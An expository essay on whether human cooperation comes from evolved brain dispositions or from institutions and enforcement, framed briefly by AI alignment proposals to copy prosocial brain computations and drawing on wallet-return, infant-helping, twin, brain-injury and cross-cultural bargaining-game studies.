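# Is Human Cooperativeness a Property of Brains or of Institutions and Environments?

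## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

Human beings cooperate with strangers on a scale that no other primate matches. They pay taxes, trade with people they will never see again and hand in lost property they could have kept. Cooperating means accepting a loss, or forgoing a gain, in a way that benefits others or the group. Some researchers attribute the scale of human cooperation to the mind, which they think evolved to care about other people and about fairness. Others attribute it to institutions, meaning shared sets of rules and the means of upholding them, from courts and police to gossip and ostracism. Van Bavel, Pärnamets and colleagues (2022), in *How neurons, norms, and institutions shape group cooperation*, trace this dispute to Thomas Hobbes, who thought institutions hold selfish impulses in check, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought goodwill belongs to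 human nature.

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to ask this question. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (Cameron Berg, 2022) proposes working out which computations in the brain produce prosocial behaviour (helping, sharing, fairness, honesty and restraint from harm, whatever the motive) and building a refined version of them into artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. If cooperativeness lies in the brain, copying the brain might copy it, but if it lies in the surroundings, the copy may lose it when they change. One reader of the proposal asked whether human values stay stable only because people live among many others of roughly equal power. In *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the speaker started from institutions, arguing that societies bring people into line through social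 processes that mark behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving everyone the same innate preferences.

### Three layers in one act

Much human behaviour does not fit properly into a two-way split between brain and surroundings. For example, a stranger hands a hotel receptionist a lost wallet, and the receptionist must decide whether to contact the owner. An innate disposition may favour returning it, meaning a tendency that develops in nearly all human brains without specific teaching, such as discomfort at another person's loss. An internalised norm may favour it too, meaning a rule that the receptionist learned from a society and follows even when nobody enforces it, for instance that keeping what you find is stealing. Enforcement may also affect the decision, meaning monitoring, reward and punishment that act on the receptionist now, through a camera over the desk or a colleague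 who saw the wallet arrive.

Internalised norms don't fit neatly on either side of the division between brains and institutions, because people learn them from their society but carry them in their brains. A copy of an adult's entire brain would include that person's norms, whereas a machine with only the innate drives would have to learn its norms from somewhere and might learn different ones.

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) gave thousands of real employees the receptionist's choice. Their assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries, then left without giving contact details. Each wallet held a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held local currency worth US$13.45. Employees reported 40 percent of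 the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it, and the rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. Economic models of pure self-interest predict the opposite, that honesty falls as the reward for dishonesty grows. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried US$94.15. The reporting rate in those countries rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with US$13.45 and 72 percent with US$94.15.

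Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the rise, because witnesses, security cameras and differences in lost-property law between American states did not meaningfully affect it. Concern for the owner explains part of the honesty, since employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is valuable only to the owner, than one without. In surveys by Cohn and colleagues, people also said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing.

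Yet the share of wallets returned ranged from 14 percent in the lowest country to 76 percent in the highest, and most of that variation remained after the researchers allowed for national wealth. Return rates were higher where political institutions were more inclusive and where moral values extended beyond the in-group. These correlations don't show whether people were following norms they learned in childhood or responding to institutions that still affected them. The employees were also on duty and subject to workplace rules, so even those at counters without cameras were acting within an institution. A cause common to nearly all the countries could explain why fuller wallets are returned more often, but the fivefold gap between countries requires a cause that differs between them.

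The boundary between norm and enforcement can also be unclear within one person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human social drives as a possible model for AI, says that when he feels tempted to say something false, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. Nobody is enforcing anything then, so his honesty counts as an internalised norm. But Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the picture would still work for someone who knew that no one could ever catch them.

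### Why no percentage answers the question

If the brain and its surroundings interact to produce cooperation, we cannot say what percentage comes from the brain. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay about genes and environments first published in 1974. He gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, there is no way to measure each man's share, because the wall needs both jobs. The same reasoning applies to people and their surroundings.

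Scientists usually ask instead how much of the variation in behaviour is associated with differences between people and how much with differences between their surroundings, a question that does have a numerical answer. That answer applies only to one population at one time. Suppose half of all people are scrupulous and half are casual, and that they live in equal numbers in towns with different levels of enforcement. The table gives invented figures for the share of lost wallets that each group returns.

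| Enforcement in the town | Scrupulous people | Casual people |
|---|---|---|
| Very lax | 50% | 30% |
| Fairly lax | 65% | 45% |
| Fairly strict | 75% | 55% |
| Very strict | 90% | 70% |

The share of variance that persons account for depends on which towns a researcher studies, even when the people and the 20-point gap between the two groups stay the same. If the study covers only the two middle towns, persons account for 80 percent of the variance. Each group lies 10 points from the average and each town lies 5, and variance uses squares, so the comparison is 100 to 25. If it covers only the two extreme towns, each town lies 20 points from the average, so the comparison is 100 to 400 and persons account for 20 percent.

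In that table, enforcement adds the same amount to everybody's honesty, but real causes seldom combine so simply. In one hypothetical town, strict policing leads everyone to return 90 percent of wallets. In another, with no enforcement, scrupulous people return 60 percent and casual people return 10 percent. Character therefore makes a difference of 50 points in the second town and none in the first. Analysis of variance across the two towns attributes about 71 percent of the variance to the towns and splits the rest evenly between persons and an interaction term, which cannot be attributed to either factor alone. An observer who had seen only policed towns would conclude that character does not matter, and would badly mispredict how people would behave if enforcement ended.

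People's traits and their surroundings also tend to be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* uses the example of basketball, where tall, athletic children get more coaching, so part of what looks like the effect of their genes is the effect of their training. Cooperative people may likewise seek out well-run towns, or build them. According to the entry, most philosophers of biology accept Lewontin's criticism, though a few, such as Neven Sesardic, dissent, and part of the disagreement is empirical because it depends on how large the interaction terms are. Small interactions would make the shares easier to interpret, but the shares would still change with the range of surroundings, as the table shows.

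A trait that hardly varies is not necessarily innate. Block's *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996) separates what causes a trait from what causes differences in it. Genes give people five fingers, yet most of the variation in finger number comes from accidents and from problems before birth. When only women wore earrings, a chromosomal difference accounted for most of the variation in who wore them, though no gene codes for earrings. A trait can also barely vary and still depend wholly on surroundings, and this possibility matters most for cooperation. Native language, an example from Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles*, would vary as much as it does now if everyone had identical genes. Yet in a village where everyone grew up with Icelandic, it does not vary at all, even though they all learned it. If nearly everyone in an orderly city returns wallets, that uniformity is consistent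 with an innate disposition, a norm that every child there learns, or enforcement that works on everybody.

### Comparisons that do inform

The most useful evidence comes from cases where one possible cause of cooperation changes and the others stay roughly the same. For example, researchers can change a group's rules while keeping the same members. If cooperation collapses within an hour of the group losing the power to punish, the members' brains and upbringing have not had time to change, though their expectations of one another may have.

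Researchers can also have different societies play the same game, so that the formal rules stay fixed while the players' norms differ. The results are hard to interpret because players bring habits and expectations from home. *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2021) points out that differences between societies might reflect norms people absorbed from those around them, or self-interested people being used to different markets and different chances of meeting a partner again.

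Comparing different brains within one society, such as those of infants, twins and people with brain injuries, can show what a person needs to learn norms and respond to enforcement. It provides much less evidence about how the same people would behave without that society around them.

Many of these studies use economic games, in which people make choices for real money, usually without knowing who the other players are. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. No rule punishes keeping everything, so a gift reflects something the giver brought to the game.

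In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so those who reject low offers are paying to punish the proposer. The risk of rejection gives even a selfish proposer a reason to be fair. Comparing what people give in this game and in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, provides a rough measure of how much generosity comes from fear of rejection.

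In the public goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment and chooses how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whatever each one gave. With *n* players, an endowment *E* and a multiplier *m*, a player who contributes *c* ends with *E* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × (total contributions). As long as *m* is greater than 1 and smaller than *n*, each dollar contributed makes the group richer and the contributor poorer. With four players, $10 each and a pool that doubles, everyone ends with $20 if all contribute everything. If one player keeps the $10 while the others contribute theirs, that player ends with $25 and the rest with $15.

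### Evolved preferences or better rules

In *Human Cooperation and Its Evolution*, the closing chapter of their 2011 book, the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that human cooperation depends on evolved social preferences, meaning concern for other people's welfare or for fairness. Early humans hunted large animals, which was risky and took years to learn, and their children depended on adults for a long time. Groups that shared food and child care therefore gained a great deal. But a benefit to the group does not explain why an individual would contribute to it. In a war or environmental crisis involving many people, a purely self-regarding person would not contribute, whatever the others did, so at least some people must have had other motives.

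Bowles and Gintis argue that institutions kept natural selection from weeding out altruists. Food sharing reduced the disadvantage of being an altruist within a band, upbringing instilled norms that served the group, and bands with many altruists did well in often lethal competition with other bands. Even this account of the evolved mind therefore includes institutions from the start. Bowles and Gintis also grant that incentives and sanctions, often those of the state, support most cooperation today, but they argue that trust and fairness have to fill the gaps that laws and contracts leave. An employer cannot write down every bit of effort a job requires, for example, and a buyer often cannot check quality. The evolutionary part of their argument relies heavily on models and simulations, and they concede that conclusive evidence about origins will remain hard to find.

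Powers and colleagues defend the rival position, that institutions let largely self-interested people cooperate at scale. They distinguish the decision-making mechanism, which turns a situation into behaviour, from the rules of the game, which determine the outcome of that behaviour. Hunter-gatherer camps of about 30 people and modern states face the same two kinds of problem. In exchange problems, whoever hands over goods first risks getting nothing back. In collective action problems, people can enjoy what others built without helping. Both get harder as groups grow, because partners know less about each other and each contribution matters less. Powers and colleagues argue that the roughly 10,000 years since farming began are too short a time for genetic evolution to have changed the mind much.

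Powers and colleagues judge that the evidence favours the view that large societies hold together because people changed the rules until cooperating benefited them. The alternative is that people copied the majority, or prestigious individuals, whether or not they benefited. Medieval merchants paid a private court to find out whether a trading partner had unsettled disputes, and buyers on eBay now consult ratings for much the same purpose. The Kapauku Papuans, a small-scale society, have around 120 rules, while the United States brought 40,000 new laws into effect in 2014. The main evidence about how people decide is that players in repeated public goods games often come to act on their own payoffs as they gain experience. Powers and colleagues do not claim that people are perfectly rational, and they say that real minds probably mix several ways of deciding. They also do not assume that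 rules serve everyone, noting that rulers in ancient Egypt shaped them in their own favour.

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Powers and colleagues call acts "cooperative" only if they leave the actor better off in the end, and "altruistic" if they leave the actor worse off. The remaining question is whether people who cooperate, and people who punish those who don't, gain at least as much as they give up. Powers and colleagues suggest looking at the punishers. If people benefit from monitoring and sanctioning others, good rules may be enough to sustain cooperation, but if they lose by it, something in the mind must motivate them to do it anyway.

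The wallet experiment is hard to explain by simple self-interest, since the employees had little to gain from honesty and gave up more money by returning fuller wallets. But it does not settle the matter in favor of Bowles and Gintis. Powers and colleagues allow for the possibility that people, whose minds evolved in small camps where reputations spread quickly, still behave honestly when it no longer benefits them.

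Van Bavel and colleagues offer a framework compatible with both positions. On their account, the brain assigns each option a value, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, combines the inputs. The value depends on the possible outcomes for oneself and others, how probable they seem, and social preferences. In its simplest form, an option's value could be written as the sum, over its possible outcomes, of *p* × (own gain + *w* × others' gain), where *p* is the outcome's probability and *w* is the weight the person gives to other people.

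For the receptionist, a law against keeping lost property adds a fine to the possible outcomes, a camera makes the fine more probable, and a moral education may raise *w*. Social norms can act in all three ways. The framework does not establish which influence is strongest, and it is flexible enough to fit most results after the fact. But it does show what to look for when enforcement disappears. If *w* holds steady, some cooperation should survive. If *w* needs regular support from other people, cooperation may continue for a while and then fade.

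## What infants, twins and people with brain injuries show

If people have some innate concern for others, children too young to know many of their society's rules should show it. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) looked for it in 24 infants aged 18 months, when children are only starting to talk.

### Helping in infants and chimpanzees

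An adult the infants had just met ran into ten different problems in front of them. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while carrying magazines. Each task had a control version without the problem, such as one where he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. For every task, twelve infants saw the problem and twelve saw the control. The controls let Warneken and Tomasello distinguish helping from a liking for picking things up or opening doors.

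In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the adult had a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and in 84 percent of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, while the adult was still looking only at the object and had not mentioned his difficulty. Nobody rewarded or praised them. Some parents may already have encouraged their children to help, but Warneken and Tomasello argue that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much verbal encouragement, and many of the tasks would have been new to them. Researchers have since seen toddlers help this way in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, according to the review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, though how often they help varies between cultures.

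Three young chimpanzees that had lived with humans all their lives faced the same basic tasks, with a caretaker they knew well. All three fetched objects that were out of her reach. One did so 10 times out of a possible 13 when she was trying to get the object, and 3 times when she was not. The other two did so 9 and 5 times when she was trying, and never when she was not. None reliably helped with the cabinet doors or the other kinds of problem, perhaps because an outstretched arm is easier to interpret.

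Three hand-reared chimpanzees aren't a representative sample of their species, but later experiments suggested the result was more general. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. Chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

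The chimpanzee results make it likely that some readiness to help is older than our species. But this readiness is a poor explanation for the scale of human cooperation, since chimpanzees share it and do not cooperate with thousands of strangers. Helping also took the infants only a few seconds and a few steps, and they did not have to give up anything they wanted to keep.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

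Another line of research seemed to show moral judgement at an even earlier age, before babies had learned any moral rules. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying to climb a hill, a helper that pushed it up and a hinderer that pushed it down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, most infants reached for the helper.

The result has not held up well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger replication by ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, which tested 567 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months at 37 laboratories. About 49 percent chose the helper. In a control condition,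 where the characters pushed an object that showed no apparent goal, about 56 percent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

Some evidence still supports a preference for helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants watched a scene involving a ball instead of a hill and looked more at the helper. The researchers suggest that the ball scene may produce a larger effect, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. ManyBabies acknowledges in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples alone cannot fix the limits of current methods. Infants may therefore prefer helpers, but the evidence is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. The toddler experiments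 don't depend on this preference, because they measured what children did for another person rather than which character they liked.

### Children grow towards the adults around them

Toddlers give up almost nothing when they hand someone a marker, but giving away food is harder. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), House, Silk and colleagues had 326 children aged 3 to 14 choose between two trays of food. In one version, one tray held two pieces for the chooser and none for a familiar child sitting opposite, while the other tray held one piece for each. In the other version, the chooser got one piece either way and decided only whether the other child got one too. The children came from Los Angeles, a Fijian island, Aka foragers in central Africa, Himba herders in Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Martu of Australia. The study also included 120 adults,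 from every group except the Martu.

Free sharing rose steadily with age and differed little between societies. Costly sharing fell in all six societies as children approached middle childhood, which begins at around six. After that the societies diverged, and older children moved towards the sharing level of adults in their own society. Confusion probably does not explain the pattern, because by about age five children reliably chose two pieces each over one piece each. In costly trials, they also chose the even split more often when a real child was opposite them (34 percent) than when nobody was there (22 percent).

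Children in different societies grow up to share different amounts, which is evidence against a fixed, evolved level of generosity. But this difference alone doesn't show that norms cause it, since the children also have different amounts of food, different relatives nearby and different chances of getting a favour back. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) therefore tested norms directly, with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. This time the recipient was absent and anonymous. Before choosing whether to split two rewards evenly or keep both, each child watched a video in which a local adult said that splitting was right and keeping both was wrong, that keeping both was right and splitting was wrong, or that either was fine.

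The videos worked in all six societies where the researchers could use all three. Their regression estimates imply that, compared with the neutral video, the generous one multiplied the odds of sharing by about four and the selfish one cut them by more than half. Allowing the pattern of development to differ between societies did not improve the statistical model. Children who saw the neutral video began to choose like local adults at about age eight, and did so reliably from about ten. By then their choices also matched what local adults judged to be correct.

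Children everywhere probably develop a capacity to learn norms and to make some sacrifice to follow them, but which norms they learn depends on their society. This capacity is not the same as kindness, because children became less generous when an adult told them that selfishness was right. Children seem to learn a norm well before they will make a sacrifice to follow it. In an American study that House and colleagues discuss, three- and four-year-olds said that they and others ought to share equally, but children did not do so until they were seven or eight.

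This account has weaknesses. The growth in children's response to the generous video was modest, with an interval that just touched zero, and their response to the selfish one showed no clear growth. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded by age four, and House and colleagues suggest that they may simply have been doing what they thought adults wanted. The early fall in costly sharing did not reappear in the second experiment, perhaps because young children are more generous to someone they can see. Similar experience may also partly explain the similar timing across societies, since many societies bring children into the wider community in middle childhood.

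Even so, newer work supports the same conclusion. Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 from five societies. According to Duke University, where Amir teaches, young children in all five at first mostly maximised their own rewards, and their choices then diverged in line with local norms. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) studied 535 children aged 5 to 15 and found that children also start to enforce norms on others, even when doing so means giving something up themselves.

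This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are born valuing others' gains by a fixed amount. Toddlers help strangers when they give up almost nothing by doing so, and slightly older children mostly keep the food when sharing means having less of it. Between those ages and adulthood, how much they value others' gains changes by different amounts in different places.

### What twins can and cannot show

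People within one society also differ in how cooperative they are, and twin studies estimate how much of that variation is associated with genes. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in cooperativeness than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes, assuming that families do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect cooperativeness. The share of variation attributed to genes is called heritability. A simple estimate of it is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins.

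Cesarini and colleagues had twins in Sweden and the United States play the trust game. One player receives money and may send some of it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives the correlations between twins.

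| Behaviour and country | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, United States | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Trust, Sweden | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthiness, United States | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Trustworthiness, Sweden | 0.29 | 0.18 |

For trust, Cesarini and colleagues estimated heritability at 10 percent in the United States (interval 4 to 21 percent) and 20 percent in Sweden (interval 3 to 38 percent). Doubling the differences in the table gives 12 percent for the Americans, which is close, but 48 percent for the Swedes. The Swedish figure is high because fraternal twins there hardly resembled each other. If the effects of genes add up, fraternal twins should be at least half as alike as identical twins, so some of the gap between the two kinds of twins is probably due to chance, which can easily distort small correlations.

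Identical twins who grow up together share their genes, their parents and their country, yet no correlation in the table exceeds 0.29. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because a choice in a laboratory game only roughly reflects a person's habits. Even so, the genetic contribution to this kind of behaviour does not look large.

Later studies disagree about how heritable trust is. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence in a population sample of 1,012. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, studied more than 7,000 adolescent twins in the United Kingdom and estimated heritability at 57 percent for trust in people generally and 51 percent for trust in friends. In their DNA analysis, common variants accounted for 21 percent of the genetic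 variance in general trust and 43 percent in trust of friends, though the study had little statistical power to estimate this. They suggest that interactions between genes and social surroundings might account for some of the rest. Differences in age, measures and populations could all have contributed to the disagreement between the two studies.

Even the highest of these figures would provide little evidence about institutions, because a heritability estimate applies only to the range of environments in the sample, and every twin in the Swedish sample lived with Swedish laws, courts and schools. If a new law led every Swede to return the same additional amount in the trust game, Swedes would become more trustworthy, but the heritability of trustworthiness would not change. Comparing Sweden with the United States does not solve this problem, because researchers calculate each figure from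 differences within one country.

Twin studies can show whether the influence of genes depends on surroundings if researchers vary those surroundings within the study. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, asked twins how much they would put into a common pool without knowing what the others gave, and how much they would give in response to various contributions from the others. Heritability was fairly small throughout, but larger when the others had contributed more. A plausible explanation is that most people, whatever their character, hold back when their partners are stingy, but can either give back or take advantage when their partners are generous. If so, genetic differences affect cooperation mainly in groups that already cooperate.

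### Damage to the frontal lobes

A brain injury can change a person far more than ordinary genetic variation does, while the society around them stays the same. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of the brain of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* recounts that he survived with his general intelligence intact, but people who knew him reported that he had gone from courteous and diligent to antisocial. One nineteenth-century case is weak evidence, and the best-known descriptions of Gage concern the period soon after the accident. But doctors have since seen similar changes in patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, caused by an accident, a stroke or a burst blood vessel.

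According to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, these patients generally still know social norms and conventions even when they violate them. They also do badly at tasks in which a previously rewarded choice stops being rewarded, and they have particular trouble learning from negative feedback, although they understand the rules. Those who do worse at these tasks tend to be more disinhibited in daily life. This matters for institutions as well as norms, because a fine or a colleague's disapproval can improve someone's behaviour only if their brain lets them learn from unpleasant consequences.

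Early damage seems to have worse effects on moral development. Anderson and colleagues described two people, aged 20 and 23 when studied, who had injured the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in early childhood. Van Bavel and colleagues think this region combines the inputs to a decision into a single value. Both patients lacked empathy and behaved amorally. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, which reviews their cases, also cites studies in which earlier damage led to milder problems with general thinking but more severe ones with social and moral reasoning. Adults who suffer such an injury have already learned their society's norms, but a child may need the region to learn them, which would fit the experiments on children's sharing.

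The first report of a patient with a very early injury of this kind, from 1948, described a "primary social defect". *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* reports that in most cases since then, the child was injured at age four or younger, and that some of the problems became obvious only years later, when social demands increased. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) described psychiatric problems in a 14-year-old boy whose left ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been malformed since before birth, rather than damaged in an accident.

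The childhood cases are very few, and doctors are more likely to publish a striking case than one in which a child with a similar injury grew up without trouble. A serious injury also changes how parents, teachers and other children treat the injured child, so the child's surroundings change too. The adult cases are more persuasive on this point because the change follows the injury in a person who had behaved normally for decades.

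### How much psychopathy predicts

Psychopathy involves callousness, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Some researchers regard it as a disorder of brain development, but clinicians do not diagnose it by examining the brain. Most use the Psychopathy Checklist, whose 20 items cover both personality, such as a lack of remorse, and conduct, such as an unstable and antisocial way of life.

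People with higher psychopathy scores tend to do more harm to others. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.30 with sexual aggression overall. Other meta-analyses it cites found correlations of 0.36 with violence used as a means to an end, 0.35 with violence in reaction to provocation and 0.23 with aggression in laboratory tasks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that psychopathy scores have in common with each measure, which ranges from about 5 to 13 percent.

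Predictions about individuals are useful but far from certain. *Psychopathy and Sadism* describes work by Eher and colleagues in which the checklist predicted violent reoffending with an "area under the curve" of 0.72. This means that if one person who reoffended violently and one who did not were picked at random, the reoffender would have the higher score 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

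Critics question what these figures mean. Criminal versatility is one of the checklist's items, so the checklist predicts later offences partly from past ones, which would work whatever was happening in the brain. *Personality disorders and violence* reports that some forensic psychiatrists do not accept psychopathy as a valid condition. Lilienfeld and colleagues argue that researchers should stop relying on total scores, because the parts of the scale are associated with very different personality traits. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* pooled eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found a correlation of −0.01 between total scores and emotional responsiveness, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09. If psychopathy were simply an inability to respond emotionally, that correlation should have been clearly negative. The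 parts of the scale may have opposite effects that cancel out in the total, but the total score still cannot be used to measure a lack of emotion.

The range of surroundings is narrow here too. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies with 10,460 participants from 12 countries, all of them high-income. Such research can help a court in Sweden or Canada decide whom to release, but it gives little idea of how often people with low scores would turn to violence where nobody would stop them, or where the authorities ordered it.

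### Necessary and sufficient

The patients with frontal damage lived under the same laws as their neighbours and faced the same risk of losing friends or a job, but these pressures did not make up for the abilities they had lost. Ordinary cooperation therefore depends on certain brain functions, including the ability to learn norms and to let penalties and other people's feelings affect a choice. These functions may not be enough to produce cooperation, just as a child with a healthy capacity for language won't speak Icelandic without being exposed to it. To find out whether healthy brains are enough, researchers have to study how people with healthy brains behave when the society around them changes.

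## Bargaining games in fifteen small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s, almost all the players in ultimatum game experiments were university students. In Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Ljubljana and Yogyakarta, proposers offered 40 to 50 percent of the money on average, and responders often rejected offers below 20 percent. Students in Jerusalem offered only 36 percent, but the results were similar enough that many economists thought people everywhere had an innate sense of fairness, an innate taste for punishing unfairness, or both.

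### An odd result in the Amazon

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon. Machiguenga families produce nearly everything they need, rarely work with other families and have almost no experience of anonymous trade. As Henrich (2000) reported in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, 21 pairs played for about 2.3 days' pay. Proposers offered 26 percent on average, and the most common offer was 15 percent. Ten offers were 20 percent or less, yet only one responder refused.

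To check whether his methods had caused the difference, Henrich ran the game again with 15 pairs of anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles. He explained the game himself from the same instructions, set the stake at $160 (again about 2.3 days' pay) and told the students that their partners came from their own department, which was about as large as the Machiguenga village's adult population. Proposers offered 48 percent on average. Afterwards, students said they would have rejected unfair offers, usually meaning those below 25 percent. Several Machiguenga said they would take any money, however much the proposer kept, and seemed to see being the responder as just bad luck. The few Machiguenga who offered half had spent the most time with Westerners, especially missionaries, and may have learned the idea from them.

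### The same game in fifteen places

The unusual village, known as the "Machiguenga outlier", could have been a fluke. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) describes how it led to a project in which 12 experienced fieldworkers took the game to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. The societies included foragers, slash-and-burn farmers, nomadic herders and settled farmers. Players never learned who their partners were, played only once and divided at least a day's local wage. In ordinary life, people may share because they care about others or because they want a good reputation and future favours. Playing anonymously and only once is meant to remove the second reason.

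*“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from 564 pairs. Mean offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent according to the paper's text, and from 25 to 57 percent according to the paper's table. Both ranges are far wider than the range among students. The table below shows nine of the societies.

| Society | Main livelihood | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
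|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 57% | Not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and farming | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Farming and foraging | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
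| Machiguenga, Peru | Farming and foraging | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Farming and foraging | 25% | 0 of 14 |

In Lamalera, 63 percent of proposers offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more. When a whaling crew there brings in a large catch, a designated person carefully divides it into set shares for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community. The stake was worth ten days' wages, so splitting it may have felt like dividing a whale. (The fieldworker gave responders made-up offers, so the rejections cannot be compared with those elsewhere.)

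The Hadza made low offers and rejected 24 percent of them. They share a lot of meat, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat home. According to Henrich and colleagues, the Hadza share because they fear gossip and ostracism. The Aché also live partly by hunting, but a successful Aché hunter may leave his catch outside camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. Aché proposers mostly offered 40 or 50 percent, and nobody rejected an offer.

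The Au and Gnau sometimes offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers about as often as low ones. In their villages, accepting a gift creates a debt, which the giver may call in at an awkward time, and people who can't repay lose status. Refusing a large gift from a stranger therefore makes sense there, even though nobody could have collected the debt in this game.

These parallels are plausible, but they are easy to find once the results are known. If the Hadza had made high offers, their extensive meat sharing would have seemed to explain why. Randolph Grace and Simon Kemp make a similar point in a commentary published with the article. They found that people in countries with higher social spending rejected more ultimatum offers, then showed that they could also have explained the opposite result.

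In Conambo, an Ecuadorian community, Achuar proposers offered 43 percent on average and Quichua proposers offered 25 percent. The two groups live side by side and often intermarry, and the fieldworker paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The samples were small, with 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers, but neither the local environment nor the responders can explain the gap.

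### Generosity or caution?

To separate generosity from fear of rejection, Henrich and colleagues used the actual rejections to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most. In most of the societies where they could do this, people offered more than that amount, though the difference could have been chance among the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania. Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the extra generosity. The Shona of Zimbabwe, for example, would have to be as happy with 4 cents for certain as with an even chance of $9.

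But proposers didn't know how often people would reject their offers. Henrich and colleagues concede that selfish proposers who assumed people would often reject low offers would have offered about as much as many of these proposers did. The ultimatum offers alone are therefore weak evidence of generosity.

The dictator game is better evidence because the recipient cannot refuse. Fieldworkers ran it in three of the societies. The Tsimane gave an average of 32 percent of the money, the Orma gave 31 percent, and even the Hadza, who share reluctantly at home, gave 20 percent. These averages were 86, 70 and 60 percent of what each group had offered in the ultimatum game. Few or no players gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

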